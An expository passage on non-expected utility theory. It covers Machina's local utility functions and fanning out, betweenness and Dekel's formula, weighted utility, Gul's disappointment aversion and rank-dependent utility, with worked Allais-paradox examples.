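If R and S are positive, increasing and concave, every local utility function is increasing and concave too, so the person respects dominance and is risk averse.

For Allais's options, let R be the utilities we used before (0, 1 and 1.15). An expected utility maximiser with these utilities chooses A2 and A3. Let S be 0, 1 and 1, so E[S] is the chance of winning something.

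| Option | E[R] | E[S] | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 1.50000 |
| A2 | 1.005 | 0.99 | 1.49505 |
| A3 | 0.115 | 0.10 | 0.12000 |
| A4 | 0.110 | 0.11 | 0.11605 |

This person chooses A1 and A3. To see why, recall that the steps from A1 to A2 and from A4 to A3 both move ten points of probability from $1 million to $5 million and one point to nothing. If the chance of winning something is s, the local utilities of the three outcomes are 0, 1 + s and 1.15 + s. The effect of the step is then

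0.10(1.15 + s) − 0.11(1 + s) = 0.005 − 0.01s,

which is a loss when s is above one half and a gain when it is below. Between A1 and A2, s runs from 1 down to 0.99, and the average effect is −0.00495, exactly the difference between the two values in the table. Between A4 and A3, s runs from 0.11 to 0.10 and the average effect is a gain of 0.00395.

An expected utility maximiser can also end up with these preferences. V equals the largest value of E[R + kS] − k²/2 over all numbers k, which is reached at k = E[S]. Suppose someone can prepare for a win before the draw, and an amount of preparation k lowers their utility by k²/2 but adds k if they win. They then rank the lotteries exactly as in the table, because a sure win is worth preparing for and an 11% chance hardly is. *Risk and Monotone Comparative Statics Without Independence* (Raymond and Song, 2026) cites a general result of this kind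 that Machina proved in 1984. When expected utility maximisers must act before a lottery is resolved, their preferences over lotteries are, under quite general conditions, smooth but not linear. The local utility function at each lottery is their utility function given the best action for that lottery.

### Hypothesis II and fanning out

Smoothness permits Allais's choices but does not predict them. Machina therefore added a condition that he called Hypothesis II. If F* dominates F, then for every x

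−U″(x; F*)/U′(x; F*) ≥ −U″(x; F)/U′(x; F).

In other words, as the lottery improves, the local utility function becomes more concave or stays equally concave. The quadratic form satisfies Hypothesis II if S is at least as concave as R, because a better lottery has a higher E[S], which gives S more weight in the local utility function. Hypothesis I concerns the typical shape of a single local utility function, and Machina used the two hypotheses together to explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

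In the probability triangle, the slope of the indifference curve through a lottery is given by the expected utility formula, with local utilities in place of ordinary ones:

(U_2 − U_1) / (U_3 − U_2).

A more concave local utility function makes the indifference curves steeper, so under Hypothesis II the curves fan out. In the quadratic example the slope is (1 + s)/0.15, which is 13.3 at A1 and 7.4 at A4. Allais's step has a slope of 10, so it reaches a worse indifference curve when it starts at A1 and a better one when it starts at A4.

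By 1983, researchers had reported four kinds of systematic violation of independence, and Machina argued that Hypothesis II implies all of them. One is the common consequence effect, which involves four options that form a parallelogram in the triangle. Improving the common consequence moves a pair of options up or to the left, where the indifference curves are steeper and people are therefore more inclined to choose the safer option. Hypothesis II is equivalent to this effect if the common consequence can itself be a lottery.

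In one example of the common ratio effect, the first choice is between a 90% chance of $3,000 and a 45% chance of $6,000. The line joining the two options in the triangle has a slope of 1. Dividing both chances by 450 gives the second choice, which has the same slope but lies in the lower right corner, where the curves are flatter. If the curves are steeper than 1 around the first pair and flatter than 1 around the second, the person chooses the $3,000 option first and the $6,000 option second, as the majority does.

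Another violation is oversensitivity to changes in the probability of unlikely, extreme outcomes. The slope of an indifference curve is how many percentage points of probability must move from the middle outcome to the best one to offset each point that moves from the middle to the worst. In the quadratic example, each extra point on nothing requires 13.3 extra points on $5 million at A1, where getting nothing is impossible, but only 7.4 at A4, where it is already 89% likely. Machina proved that a general version of this oversensitivity is equivalent to the common consequence effect and implies the common ratio effect. The three violations are therefore closely related, and they give Hypothesis II less support than three independent violations would.

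The remaining violation, the utility evaluation effect, appears when analysts measure a utility function. They set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of a large sum M at 1, then ask a person for the certainty equivalent of a chance p of M. This certainty equivalent gets utility p. They repeat the question with the new sum as one of the prizes to fill in the curve. An expected utility maximiser would produce the same curve for every p, but Uday Karmarkar found in 1974 that a higher p tends to give a higher curve.

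An example shows how fanning out produces this. Suppose a person finds a sum c as good as a 50% chance of M. With p = 1/2, c gets utility 1/2, and the certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of c gets utility 1/4. With p = 1/4, the certainty equivalent of a 25% chance of M gets utility 1/4. Under independence, the 50% chance of c and the 25% chance of M are equally good. If the indifference curves fan out, the 25% chance of M is better because of the common ratio effect. Its certainty equivalent is therefore larger, so the utility curve for p = 1/4 reaches utility 1/4 at a larger sum and lies below the curve for p = 1/2.

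Karmarkar had only four subjects, and the curves of one of them crossed. A later study by McCord and de Neufville found the effect for p = 1/4 but no average difference between the curves for p = 1/2 and p = 3/4.

### Is the class too broad?

Defenders of expected utility objected that a theory has almost no predictive power if it gives up independence and keeps only a complete, transitive and perhaps smooth ranking. Increasing and concave local utility functions rule out some choices, but they do not determine how people will violate independence. The mean-variance investor, for example, has smooth preferences and dislikes spreads. Yet their indifference curves get flatter towards lotteries with higher means, which is the opposite of fanning out, at least among sums for which their local utility is increasing.

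Machina replied that Hypothesis II can be refuted and makes new predictions. He took an example from a lecture by Kenneth Arrow, in which a person faces a probability p of losing a sum X. Suppose that at a 1% risk they would need a cut of 0.01 percentage points in its probability to accept a slightly larger loss. At a 2% risk, an expected utility maximiser would need a cut of 0.02 percentage points to accept the same increase, because the required cut is proportional to p. Under Hypothesis II, the required cut grows at most in proportion to p. Machina thought that such predictions could inform policy on risks like nuclear accidents, where regulators must weigh the probability of an accident against its severity.

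The reply relies on Hypothesis II rather than on smoothness, and some later experiments have contradicted that hypothesis in parts of the triangle. If Hypothesis II fails, the three theorems still hold, but Allais's choices need another explanation. Chew and Epstein (1989) contrast Machina's approach with one that weakens particular properties of expected utility and derives a formula from the resulting axioms. Models built this way are usually narrower, and so easier to refute.

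### Preferences that are not smooth

Another objection is that some important models are not smooth in Machina's sense. He assumed Fréchet differentiability, which requires the first-order approximation to hold however G approaches F. He measured the distance between two lotteries by the area between their cumulative distribution functions, which give the chance of getting a given sum or less. By this measure, changing a prize by one cent is a small change, and so is moving a little probability from one prize to another.

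Rank-dependent utility fails this requirement. Suppose someone gets $40 whether a fair coin lands heads or tails. Let utility equal money, and let the weight on a 50% chance of the better outcome be 0.4. Raising the heads prize by a dollar makes heads the better outcome, so value rises by 0.4. Lowering it by a dollar makes heads the worse outcome, with a weight of 0.6, so value falls by 0.6. Value therefore has a kink at $40 and, by the same argument, at every other sure sum, even though utility is smooth. Fréchet differentiable preferences can have a kink at an isolated sum, if a local utility function has one there, but not at every sum.

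According to *On the Economic Meaning of Machina's Fréchet Differentiability Assumption*, a note from 2001, the assumption implies second-order risk aversion, meaning that the risk premium on a fair bet falls with the square of the bet's size. People with such preferences buy full insurance only if extra coverage costs no more than the losses it is expected to pay for. The note also finds that people with Fréchet differentiable preferences maximise the mean payoff if their risk aversion is unchanged both when a fixed sum is added to every payoff and when all payoffs are multiplied by the same factor.

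Theorists responded by weakening the assumption. Raymond and Song compare three versions:

- Fréchet differentiability requires the approximation to hold for every approach to F.
- Hadamard differentiability requires it only along smooth paths.
- Gateaux differentiability requires it only along straight lines, as one lottery is mixed into another.

Whenever more than one of these derivatives exists, they give the same local utility function. The Fréchet and Hadamard versions differ only when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, so they are the same in a triangle with three fixed sums. Rank-dependent utility is Hadamard differentiable if its weighting function w has a bounded derivative. The slope of its local utility function at x is then u′(x) times the slope of w at the chance of getting more than x. Some betweenness preferences are not even Gateaux differentiable.

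Chew, Karni and Safra showed in 1987 that most of Machina's basic results hold under weaker smoothness, and that many of them apply to rank-dependent utility. Machina later showed that results about moving probability between fixed sums generally carry over, but results about changing the sums themselves usually fail because of the kinks.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, using Gateaux differentiability, show that every local utility function gives F at least as high an expected value as G exactly when a person prefers F to G and still prefers F after mixing both with any third lottery in any proportion. In the quadratic example, A1 and A2 are not such a pair, because 0.005 − 0.01s changes sign at s = 1/2. The result also covers orderings other than dominance and aversion to spreads. For example, suppose a firm has smooth preferences and its shareholders maximise expected utility. The firm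 respects every unanimous preference of its shareholders if and only if each of its local utility functions is a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant.

Differentiability is unnecessary for one large class of preferences. Sarver (2018), in *Supplement to "Dynamic Mixture-Averse Preferences"*, considers functions V that are convex in the probabilities, so that a mixture is never worth more than the weighted average of its parts. Under a mild continuity condition, any such V is the supremum of the expected values of a set of functions. In the quadratic example these functions are R + kS − k²/2. Sarver proves that V respects dominance if and only if the functions can be chosen so that none of them ever decreases. V respects both dominance and risk aversion if and only if they can be chosen to be concave as well.

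The approach also extends to lotteries over several goods, such as wealth and health. The local utility function then has one argument for each good. *Local Utility and Multivariate Risk Aversion* generalises Machina's second theorem to this case by showing that a person dislikes every mean-preserving increase in risk across the goods if and only if all the local utility functions are concave.

### When the starting point moves

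Machina's theorems concern the shape of each local utility function separately. Many economic questions also depend on how that function changes from one lottery to another. A standard example is whether people take more risk as they become richer. Under expected utility, the answer depends on whether the Arrow–Pratt ratio falls as x rises. Outside expected utility, extra wealth also changes the local utility function, because it changes the lottery.

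For example, the mean-variance investor's local utility functions are all quadratic, with an Arrow–Pratt ratio that rises with x. An expected utility maximiser with such a function would take less risk as they became richer. But adding $1,000 to every payoff raises the mean by $1,000 and leaves the variance unchanged, so the mean-variance investor's risk premium for any gamble stays the same.

Machina recognised that his method did not settle this question. Raymond and Song give conditions that restrict both the shape of the local utility functions and how they change between lotteries. They show that requiring the expected utility condition to hold at each lottery separately is too weak to guarantee that risk aversion declines with wealth, but stronger than necessary to guarantee that people save more when their future income becomes riskier.

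## Betweenness preferences and disappointment aversion

Machina's approach replaces the independence axiom with smoothness. Betweenness preferences keep part of the axiom. They restrict how a person ranks a mixture of two lotteries against the lotteries themselves, but not how the person ranks the mixtures of each lottery with a third. The best-known betweenness model, Gul's disappointment aversion, adds one parameter to expected utility.

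### The axiom

Under betweenness, a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them. If a person prefers P to Q, they must prefer P to every mixture αP + (1−α)Q, and every such mixture to Q, for α strictly between 0 and 1. If P and Q are equally good, every mixture is as good as either, so the person does not mind if a coin flip decides between them.

*A simple proof of the representation theorem for betweenness preferences* (Akita, 2024) shows that the requirement for equally good lotteries follows from the requirement for lotteries where one is better, if preferences are continuous and rank all lotteries without cycles. Suppose P and Q are equally good, and make Q slightly worse by mixing in a small amount of a worse lottery. P is now better than the altered Q, so any mixture of the two ranks between them. As the amount of the worse lottery shrinks to zero, continuity implies that the mixture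 of P and the original Q is no better than P and no worse than Q, so it is as good as both.

Independence makes indifference curves in the probability triangle straight and parallel, whereas betweenness only makes them straight. Their slopes can therefore be greater than 10 around A1 and less than 10 around A4, as Allais's choices require. The lines still cannot cross inside the triangle, because a lottery where they crossed would have two values.

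The person in Machina's quadratic example violates the axiom, because their indifference curves bend: the slope depends on the chance of winning something. This person finds $1 million for sure as good as a 92.9% chance of $5 million, but likes a coin flip between the two less than either.

### Dekel's implicit formula

Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, derived the general formula for betweenness preferences. The value of a lottery is the number v between 0 and 1 that solves

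p_1 u(x_1, v) + … + p_n u(x_n, v) = v,

where u(x, v) is 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best, whatever v is. The left side is an expected utility, but the utility function depends on the value of the lottery that the person is judging. If u does not vary with v, the formula reduces to expected utility.

The proof uses benchmark lotteries, which give the best outcome with probability v and the worst otherwise. Every lottery is exactly as good as one benchmark, and the lottery's value is that benchmark's v. Betweenness makes the lotteries with value v form a flat surface, which is a straight line in the triangle. An expected utility maximiser could have this surface as one of their indifference surfaces. All their other surfaces would be parallel to it, so it determines their whole utility function, u(x, v), once we set the utilities of the worst and best outcomes at 0 and 1. The expected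 value of u(x, v) is v for the benchmark, and therefore for every other lottery on the surface. Repeating this for each v gives the formula.

In the triangle, we can find u for the middle outcome by drawing a line through the corner where that outcome is certain, parallel to the indifference line. This line meets the long edge, where only the best and worst outcomes are possible, and the chance of the best outcome at that point is the utility. Akita shortens the proof by observing that the lotteries at least as good as a benchmark form a convex set, and so do the worse ones. A standard theorem then gives a flat surface that separates the two sets.

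The indifference surface through a lottery Q separates the lotteries better than Q from those worse than Q, so we can compare any lottery P with Q using only the utility function for Q's value. P is better than Q exactly when its expected utility under that function is higher than Q's. Machina's method, by contrast, requires the local utility functions along a path from one lottery to the other.

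Dekel proves that a person respects dominance if and only if u(x, v) increases with x for every v, and that they are risk averse if u(x, v) is concave in x for every v. To see why the second holds, suppose Q is a mean-preserving spread of P. P has at least as high an expected utility as Q under any concave function, including the one for Q's value, so P is at least as good as Q. Similarly, if all expected utility maximisers with a certain type of utility function avoid some kind of lottery, so does anyone whose functions u(·, v) are all of that type.

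The tests work even if the value function V is not smooth in Machina's sense. Dekel constructs betweenness preferences that no differentiable function can represent. Each of his indifference lines joins a point on one edge of the triangle, at distance y from a corner, to a point on another edge at distance f(y). The function f is continuous and strictly increasing, but its slope is zero almost everywhere. If V were differentiable, its slope along the first edge would equal its slope along the second edge multiplied by the slope of f, which is zero almost everywhere. V would then be constant along the first edge, even though the person becomes better off along it.

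### Weighted utility

The simplest betweenness model with an explicit formula is weighted utility, which Soo Hong Chew published in 1983. Each outcome has a positive weight w(x) as well as a utility u(x), and

V = [p_1 w(x_1)u(x_1) + … + p_n w(x_n)u(x_n)] / [p_1 w(x_1) + … + p_n w(x_n)].

If all the weights are equal, this is expected utility. Setting V equal to v and multiplying out shows that the sum of p_i w(x_i)(u(x_i) − v) is zero. For a given v, this equation is linear in the probabilities, so if two lotteries satisfy it, their mixtures do too, as betweenness requires. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, puts the model in Dekel's form. If we scale u and w so that the worst and best outcomes have utilities 0 and 1 and weights of 1, then u(x, v) = w(x)u(x) + (1 − w(x))v.

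The outcomes in Allais's options can keep their utilities of 0, 1 and 1.15, with a weight of 2 on winning nothing and a weight of 1 on each of the other two outcomes.

| Option | Weighted sum of utilities | Sum of weights | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 | 1.005 | 1.01 | 0.9950 |
| A3 | 0.115 | 1.90 | 0.0605 |
| A4 | 0.110 | 1.89 | 0.0582 |

This person chooses A1 and A3. The weights double the probability of winning nothing relative to those of the other outcomes. The 1% chance of winning nothing in A2 counts as almost 2%, which is enough to make A1 better. In A3 and A4, the chances of winning nothing are 90% and 89%, and they count as 94.7% and 94.2%, so the extra percentage point in A3 counts as only about half a point.

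In the triangle, the indifference lines have a slope of (1 + v)/0.15, which is 13.3 at A1 and 7.1 at A4. The slope resembles the one in Machina's quadratic example, but here v is constant along each indifference curve, so the curves are straight. They fan out from a single point. HET Website's *Alternative Expected Utility* explains that this point lies outside the triangle, at negative "probabilities", so the lines never cross at an actual lottery. With our numbers, the point is at −1 on the horizontal axis and −13.3 on the vertical.

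Some weights make a person violate dominance. By Dekel's test, a person respects dominance only if w(x)(u(x) − v) increases with x for every possible v. If we move the weight of 2 from winning nothing to winning $1 million, a 1% chance of $1 million is worth 0.0198, while a 1% chance of $5 million is worth only 0.0115. The person would then prefer the smaller prize at the same odds.

### Disappointment aversion

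Weighted utility lets us choose a weight for every outcome. Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, adds only one number to expected utility, β (beta). In his model, people compare each outcome with the value of the lottery itself. An outcome is elating if its utility is above that value and disappointing if it is below. The value of the lottery is the number v at which

expected elation = (1 + β) × expected disappointment.

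Expected elation is the sum of p_i(u(x_i) − v) over the elating outcomes, and expected disappointment is the sum of p_i(v − u(x_i)) over the disappointing ones. If β is zero, the two sums are equal when v is the expected utility. If β is positive, disappointment counts for more than elation of the same size, so v must be lower. Values of β between −1 and 0 describe someone who seeks elation.

Other theories of disappointment, such as David Bell's and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's, set the prior expectation separately from the value the person ends up giving the lottery. Gul's model uses that value as the reference level.

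Gul wrote the equation differently, but *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two versions are equivalent. In Gul's version, v is the expected value of a function k_v, which equals u(x) for disappointing outcomes and (u(x) + βv)/(1 + β) for elating ones. This is Dekel's formula with k_v in place of u(·, v), apart from a difference of scale, so the model satisfies betweenness.

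If we knew which outcomes were disappointing, we could find v directly. We would count each disappointing outcome 1 + β times and take the average:

v = [sum of p_i u(x_i) over elating outcomes + (1 + β) × sum of p_i u(x_i) over disappointing outcomes] / [1 + β × total chance of disappointment].

We can find out which outcomes are disappointing by trial:

1. Assume that only the worst outcome is disappointing.
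2. Calculate v.
3. If v is no higher than the utility of any outcome that we assumed to be elating, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the next-worst outcome to the disappointing ones and go back to step 2.

If $0 is the only disappointing outcome of A2, then with β = 1, v = 1.005/1.01 = 0.9950. Since v is below 1, the utility of $1 million, the assumption holds. Expected elation is 0.0199, twice the expected disappointment of 0.00995.

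The first guess can fail. Suppose another lottery gives nothing with probability 1%, $1 million with 9% and $5 million with 90%. The first guess gives v = 1.125/1.01 = 1.114. This exceeds 1, the utility of $1 million, so $1 million is disappointing too. Counting it twice gives v = 1.215/1.10 = 1.105. This lies between the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, so we can stop.

With β = 1, A1 is worth 1, A2 0.9950, A3 0.0605 and A4 0.0582, the same values as in the table for weighted utility. Winning nothing is the only disappointing outcome in each of the risky options, so doubling the weight on disappointment is the same as giving that outcome a weight of 2. A1 is the only option that cannot disappoint. With either A3 or A4, the person will probably be disappointed.

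Gul proved that choices of Allais's kind imply a positive β. Our numbers illustrate why. Let h be the utility of $5 million, with the other utilities at 0 and 1. The person prefers A1 to A2 if

h < 1.1 + 0.1β,

and A3 to A4 if

h > 1.1(1 + 0.9β)/(1 + 0.89β).

With β = 1, any h between 1.106 and 1.2 satisfies both conditions. As β falls to zero, the range shrinks to the single point 1.1, where the person is indifferent in both choices. If β is negative, no h satisfies both.

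A person with these preferences is risk averse if and only if u is concave and β is at least zero. In that case k_v is concave for every v, since its slope falls by a factor of 1 + β where outcomes become elating, so the person is risk averse by Dekel's test. If β is negative, the slope rises at that point, and the person likes small spreads around it. If u is not concave, the person likes some spreads among outcomes that are all on the same side of v.

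Disappointment aversion can make someone risk averse even when utility is linear. Suppose utility equals money and β = 1. A coin flip that pays $100 or nothing has a value of 50/1.5, so its certainty equivalent is $33.33 and its risk premium is $16.67. If the prize falls to $10, the premium falls proportionally to $1.67.

### Fanning out, then fanning in

In the triangle, the effect of β on the indifference lines depends on whether the middle outcome is elating or disappointing. With utilities of 0, u_2 and u_3, the slope is

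(u_2 + βv) / (u_3 − u_2) when v is below u_2,

and

(1 + β)u_2 / [u_3 − u_2 + β(v − u_2)] when v is above u_2.

If β is positive, the first expression rises with v and the second falls. The indifference lines therefore fan out up to the one through the corner where the middle outcome is certain, and fan in beyond it. For Allais's payoffs with β = 1, the slope rises from 6.7 at the worst lottery to 13.3 at A1, then falls to 6.7 at the best lottery.

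This pattern contradicts Machina's Hypothesis II, under which the curves never get flatter towards better lotteries. It also separates disappointment aversion from our example of weighted utility. If the shared 89% chance in Allais's options pays $5 million instead, the safer option gives an 11% chance of $1 million and an 89% chance of $5 million, while the riskier one gives a 1% chance of nothing and a 99% chance of $5 million. Under weighted utility, the safer option is worth 1.134 and the riskier one 1.127, so the person chooses the safer one. Under disappointment aversion, the safer option loses its advantage because $1 million is now a disappointment. It is worth 1.120 and the riskier one 1.127, so the person chooses the riskier one.

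Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt (2007), in *Eliciting Gul's Theory of Disappointment Aversion by the Tradeoff Method*, consider this mixed pattern a strength of the model because several experiments had found fanning out among poor lotteries and fanning in among good ones.

### The smallest certainty equivalent

Critics of the model object that v appears on both sides of its equation. One can solve the equation for a single lottery by trial and error, but this is less helpful for finding how the best choice changes with prices or wealth. Calculus does not always help either, because the preferences are not even Gateaux differentiable. Suppose β = 1 and a person has a sure sum. Mixing in a small chance t of a prize with one more unit of utility than the sum raises value by about t/2, and mixing in the same chance of a prize with one unit less lowers it by about 2t. If value had a Gateaux derivative,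 mixing in a chance t/2 of each prize would lower it by about the average of these two changes, 0.75t. It falls by about 0.5t instead.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, found a formula that avoids the equation. Each k_v can be treated as the utility function of an expected utility maximiser, who has a certainty equivalent for the lottery. Gul's model gives the smallest of these certainty equivalents if β is positive and the largest if β is negative.

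Take the $100 coin flip again, with linear utility and β = 1. The function k_v has a kink at v dollars, above which an extra dollar adds only half as much utility. The certainty equivalent depends on where we put the kink:

| Kink at | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| $0 | $50.00 |
| $20 | $40.00 |
| $33.33 | $33.33 |
| $60 | $40.00 |
| $100 | $50.00 |

With the kink at $0 or $100, utility is linear over the whole range of the lottery, so the person is risk neutral. The kink lowers the certainty equivalent most when it lies at the certainty equivalent, because it then separates all the gains from all the losses. This is also where v solves Gul's equation.

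The same three economists had studied this kind of rule in 2015 under the name cautious expected utility. A person has a set of utility functions, calculates a lottery's certainty equivalent with each, and values the lottery at the smallest. The axiom behind the rule is negative certainty independence, which David Dillenberger proposed in 2010. Under this axiom, a lottery that is at least as good as a sure sum must remain so after we mix both with any third lottery in the same proportion. But a person who prefers a sure sum to a lottery may reverse that preference after the mixing, because the sum is no longer certain.

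Cautious expected utility allows Allais's choices but excludes the opposite pair, A2 and A4. The certainty equivalent of A1 is $1 million under every utility function. If the person ranks A2 at least as high as A1, the smallest certainty equivalent of A2 is at least $1 million, so every function in the set ranks A2 at least as high as A1. Subtracting the common 89% shows that every function also ranks A3 at least as high as A4, so the person does too.

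Disappointment aversion with a positive β satisfies negative certainty independence, so some set of utility functions was already known to represent it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues showed that the functions k_v form such a set. More generally, they proved that the smallest certainty equivalent over Dekel's functions u(·, v) represents any betweenness preference that satisfies the axiom. This result covers some models outside Gul's, including one in which the discount on an elating outcome depends on how good it is.

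The explicit form makes some problems easier. If a disappointment-averse person chooses from a set of options that contains all mixtures of its members, their best option is also best for some expected utility maximiser with a more concave utility function than u, so known results about more risk-averse investors apply. For example, a disappointment-averse investor puts less money into a risky asset than an expected utility maximiser with the same u. The formula may also describe how people reach decisions. A cautious person might value a lottery in several ways and trust the lowest value, though the 2020 paper describes this account as highly idealised.

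### Expectiles and worst cases

Bellini and colleagues connect Gul's model to a statistical method that Whitney Newey and James Powell introduced in 1987. The mean of a set of numbers is the value with the smallest average squared distance from them. If we multiply the squared distance by 1 + β for numbers below the chosen value, the minimum moves down, to what statisticians call an expectile. Gul's v is the expectile of the lottery's utility. For the $100 flip with β = 1, we minimise

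½(100 − v)² + ½ · 2v².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 100 − v = 2v, so v is again 33.33. The condition for the minimum is always Gul's balance between elation and disappointment.

They also show that, when β is positive, v is a worst case. Suppose an opponent wants to minimize the person's expected utility and may multiply the odds of any one event by 1 + β, leaving the relative chances within the event and outside it unchanged. The most damaging choice is the event in which the lottery disappoints, and the resulting expected utility is v. In the coin flip, the odds of getting nothing rise from 1:1 to 2:1, so the chance of winning $100 falls to one third and the expected value is $33.33. The minimum is the same if the opponent may distort the probabilities in any way that changes the relative odds of any two states by a factor of at most 1 + β.

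This gives another way to calculate v without checking which outcomes disappoint. We apply the averaging formula treating only the worst outcome as disappointing, then the two worst, and so on, and take the smallest result. For the lottery with chances of 1%, 9% and 90%, the results are 1.114 and 1.105, so v is 1.105. The objection that the model is implicit is therefore much weaker, though the person's reference level still depends on the whole lottery.

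The worst-case form also leads to new axioms. Gul's axioms do not include a dislike of disappointment, which appears only in the formula, but Bellini and colleagues state it as a condition on acts. Suppose X and Y are equally good, and a third act W disappoints in exactly the same states as X. Then averaging the utilities of W and Y state by state must give an act at least as good as averaging those of W and X. Combining W with X gives no protection because both disappoint together, while Y may do well when W does badly. Together with probabilistic sophistication and a condition that separates utility from attitudes to uncertainty, this condition yields Gul's model with β ≥ 0.

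Bellini and colleagues prove that a probabilistically sophisticated maxmin preference satisfies betweenness if and only if it follows Gul's model with β at or above zero. Gul and Pesendorfer (2023), in *Lorenz Expected Utility Theory*, start from preferences that do not change when all the utilities in two lotteries are shifted or rescaled together, and obtain disappointment aversion by adding betweenness and a preference for hedging. Several sets of axioms lead to Gul's formula, so it is less arbitrary than it looks.

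Bellini and colleagues also show how someone could arrive at v by learning. Suppose a rat repeatedly presses a button and gets a random amount of juice each time. After every press, it moves its estimate of the button's value towards the latest reward, by a step that shrinks over time. If shortfalls move the estimate 1 + β times as much as surpluses of the same size, the estimate converges to v. Neuroscientists have found that the brain can respond unequally to good and bad surprises, which makes such a process plausible. But the theorem concerns a lottery that repeats many times, unlike Allais's choices, which people make only once.

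### Measuring beta

To measure β, we need to separate it from the curvature of u, since both can make a person risk averse. Bellini and colleagues do this with three coin flips and one other bet. For a person with linear utility and β = 1, the procedure runs as follows. The certainty equivalent of a flip between $100 and nothing is $33.33. That of a flip between $100 and $33.33 is $55.56, and that of a flip between $33.33 and nothing is $11.11. In Gul's model, the utility of the first answer always lies exactly halfway between the utilities of the other two, whatever u and β are. We then look for the probability P at which a chance P of $55.56, with $11.11 otherwise, is as good as $33.33 for sure. This gives

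β = (2P − 1)/(1 − P).

Here P is 2/3, so β is 1. An expected utility maximiser would answer one half. The model also implies that P is the same for any pair of prizes, which makes it easy to refute.

Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt tested whether β is constant. They first found sums of money equally spaced in utility. A subject might be indifferent between a 2/3 chance of 1,000 francs, with 500 otherwise, and a 2/3 chance of some larger sum, with nothing otherwise. The experimenter then replaced the 1,000 francs with that larger sum and repeated the question. Each increase makes up for the same loss, 500 francs with probability 1/3, so each adds the same utility, whatever β is. Once utility is known, any indifference between a sure sum and a two-outcome lottery gives an estimate of β. Using data from 40 French students on monetary gains and losses, and from another experiment on years of life,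 they found that β increased with the probability of the elating outcome rather than staying constant.

The reason lies in how the model treats lotteries with two outcomes. If the better outcome has probability p, its utility gets the weight

p / [1 + β(1 − p)].

For every p strictly between 0 and 1, this is below p if β is positive and above p if β is negative. But many experiments find that people overweight small chances of the better outcome and underweight large ones. To fit both findings, β would have to be negative for small chances and positive for large ones. A single β can explain why people pay extra for certainty or why they like long shots, but not both, unless the shape of u explains part of the behavior.

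A constant β has an advantage when we observe a population instead of one person. Suppose people differ in both u and β, and we see only how often they choose each option. Lin proves that these frequencies determine the joint distribution of u and β. The proof uses lotteries so good that only the best prize is elating. Trade-offs among the other prizes then depend on u alone, and trade-offs that involve the best prize reveal β. For betweenness preferences in general, different populations can produce the same frequencies. For weighted utility, the frequencies determine the distribution when there are three possible prizes, but not when there are four or more.

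## Rank-dependent utility

In Gul's model, a one-parameter formula determines the weight on the better of two outcomes from its probability. Rank-dependent utility lets the weight be any increasing function w of that probability, so a person can overweight small chances of the better outcome and underweight large ones. It also extends the weights to lotteries with many outcomes. Quiggin (1982) introduced the model as "anticipated utility" in *A theory of anticipated utility*. Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, traces the idea to Quiggin's observation that weighting each outcome's probability separately violates dominance.

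### Weights from ranks

Order the outcomes from the best, x_1, to the worst, x_n. The chance of getting x_i or better is p_1 + … + p_i. The probability weighting function w applies to this chance, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. The decision weight of x_i is the amount that x_i adds:

d_i = w(p_1 + … + p_i) − w(p_1 + … + p_{i−1}),

and the value of the lottery is

V = d_1 u(x_1) + … + d_n u(x_n).

If w(p) = p, this is expected utility.

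Diecidue and Wakker (2001), in *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility*, give the example of a pessimist with equal chances of $30, $20 and $10. The pessimist puts half of the total weight on $10 because it is the worst outcome, a third on $20 and a sixth on $30. These weights correspond to w(1/3) = 1/6 and w(2/3) = 1/2. If utility equals money, the lottery is worth $16.67, compared with a mean of $20. If the $20 prize falls to $0, the $10 prize still has a probability of one third, but its weight drops from a half to a third because it is no longer the worst outcome.

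Baccelli, Schollmeyer and Jansen (2021), in *Risk Aversion over Finite Domains*, write the formula in a way that shows why it respects dominance. V is the utility of the worst outcome plus a weighted sum of the steps up in utility from it, where the weight on the step from x_{i+1} to x_i is w(p_1 + … + p_i). In the pessimist's case this gives 10 + 10/2 + 10/6, or 16.67 again. A dominating lottery offers at least as high a chance of reaching every step, and a higher chance of reaching some step, so the lottery's value is higher because w is increasing.

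Splitting a prize therefore no longer makes a lottery more valuable. In the earlier example, a 5% chance had a weight of 0.10 and a 10% chance had a weight of 0.15, so 5% chances of $100 and $99 were worth more than a 10% chance of $100. If these weights are values of w, the $99 prize gets a weight of only 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, and the split lottery is worth 14.95, less than the original's 15.

Diecidue and Wakker derive the formula by assuming that the attention an outcome gets, which is its weight, depends only on its own probability and on the chance of getting that outcome or worse. They also assume dominance and that the weights add up to one. Let w(p) be the weight of the best outcome when its probability is p. If we merge the best i outcomes into one, the worse outcomes keep their probabilities and ranks, and so their weights. The total weight of the best i outcomes is therefore the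 weight of the merged outcome, w(p_1 + … + p_i). Subtracting the total for the best i − 1 outcomes gives the weight of the ith. If weights depended only on the outcome's own probability, the same kind of argument would make w linear.

An outcome's weight depends on its rank but not on its distance from the other outcomes. If the pessimist's $10 prize rises to $19.99, its weight stays at a half, but once it passes $20, its weight drops to a third. Wakker considers this sudden change the model's main weakness and thinks the model can only approximate how people weigh outcomes.

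Some papers apply a function w* to the chance of getting a given outcome or worse. The two versions are equivalent if w*(p) = 1 − w(1 − p), but w* is concave where w is convex. The results below are all in terms of w.

### The dual theory

In 1987 Menahem Yaari published the case in which utility equals money, and called it the dual theory. It transforms probabilities and leaves outcomes unchanged, the reverse of expected utility, so w alone describes a person's attitude to risk.

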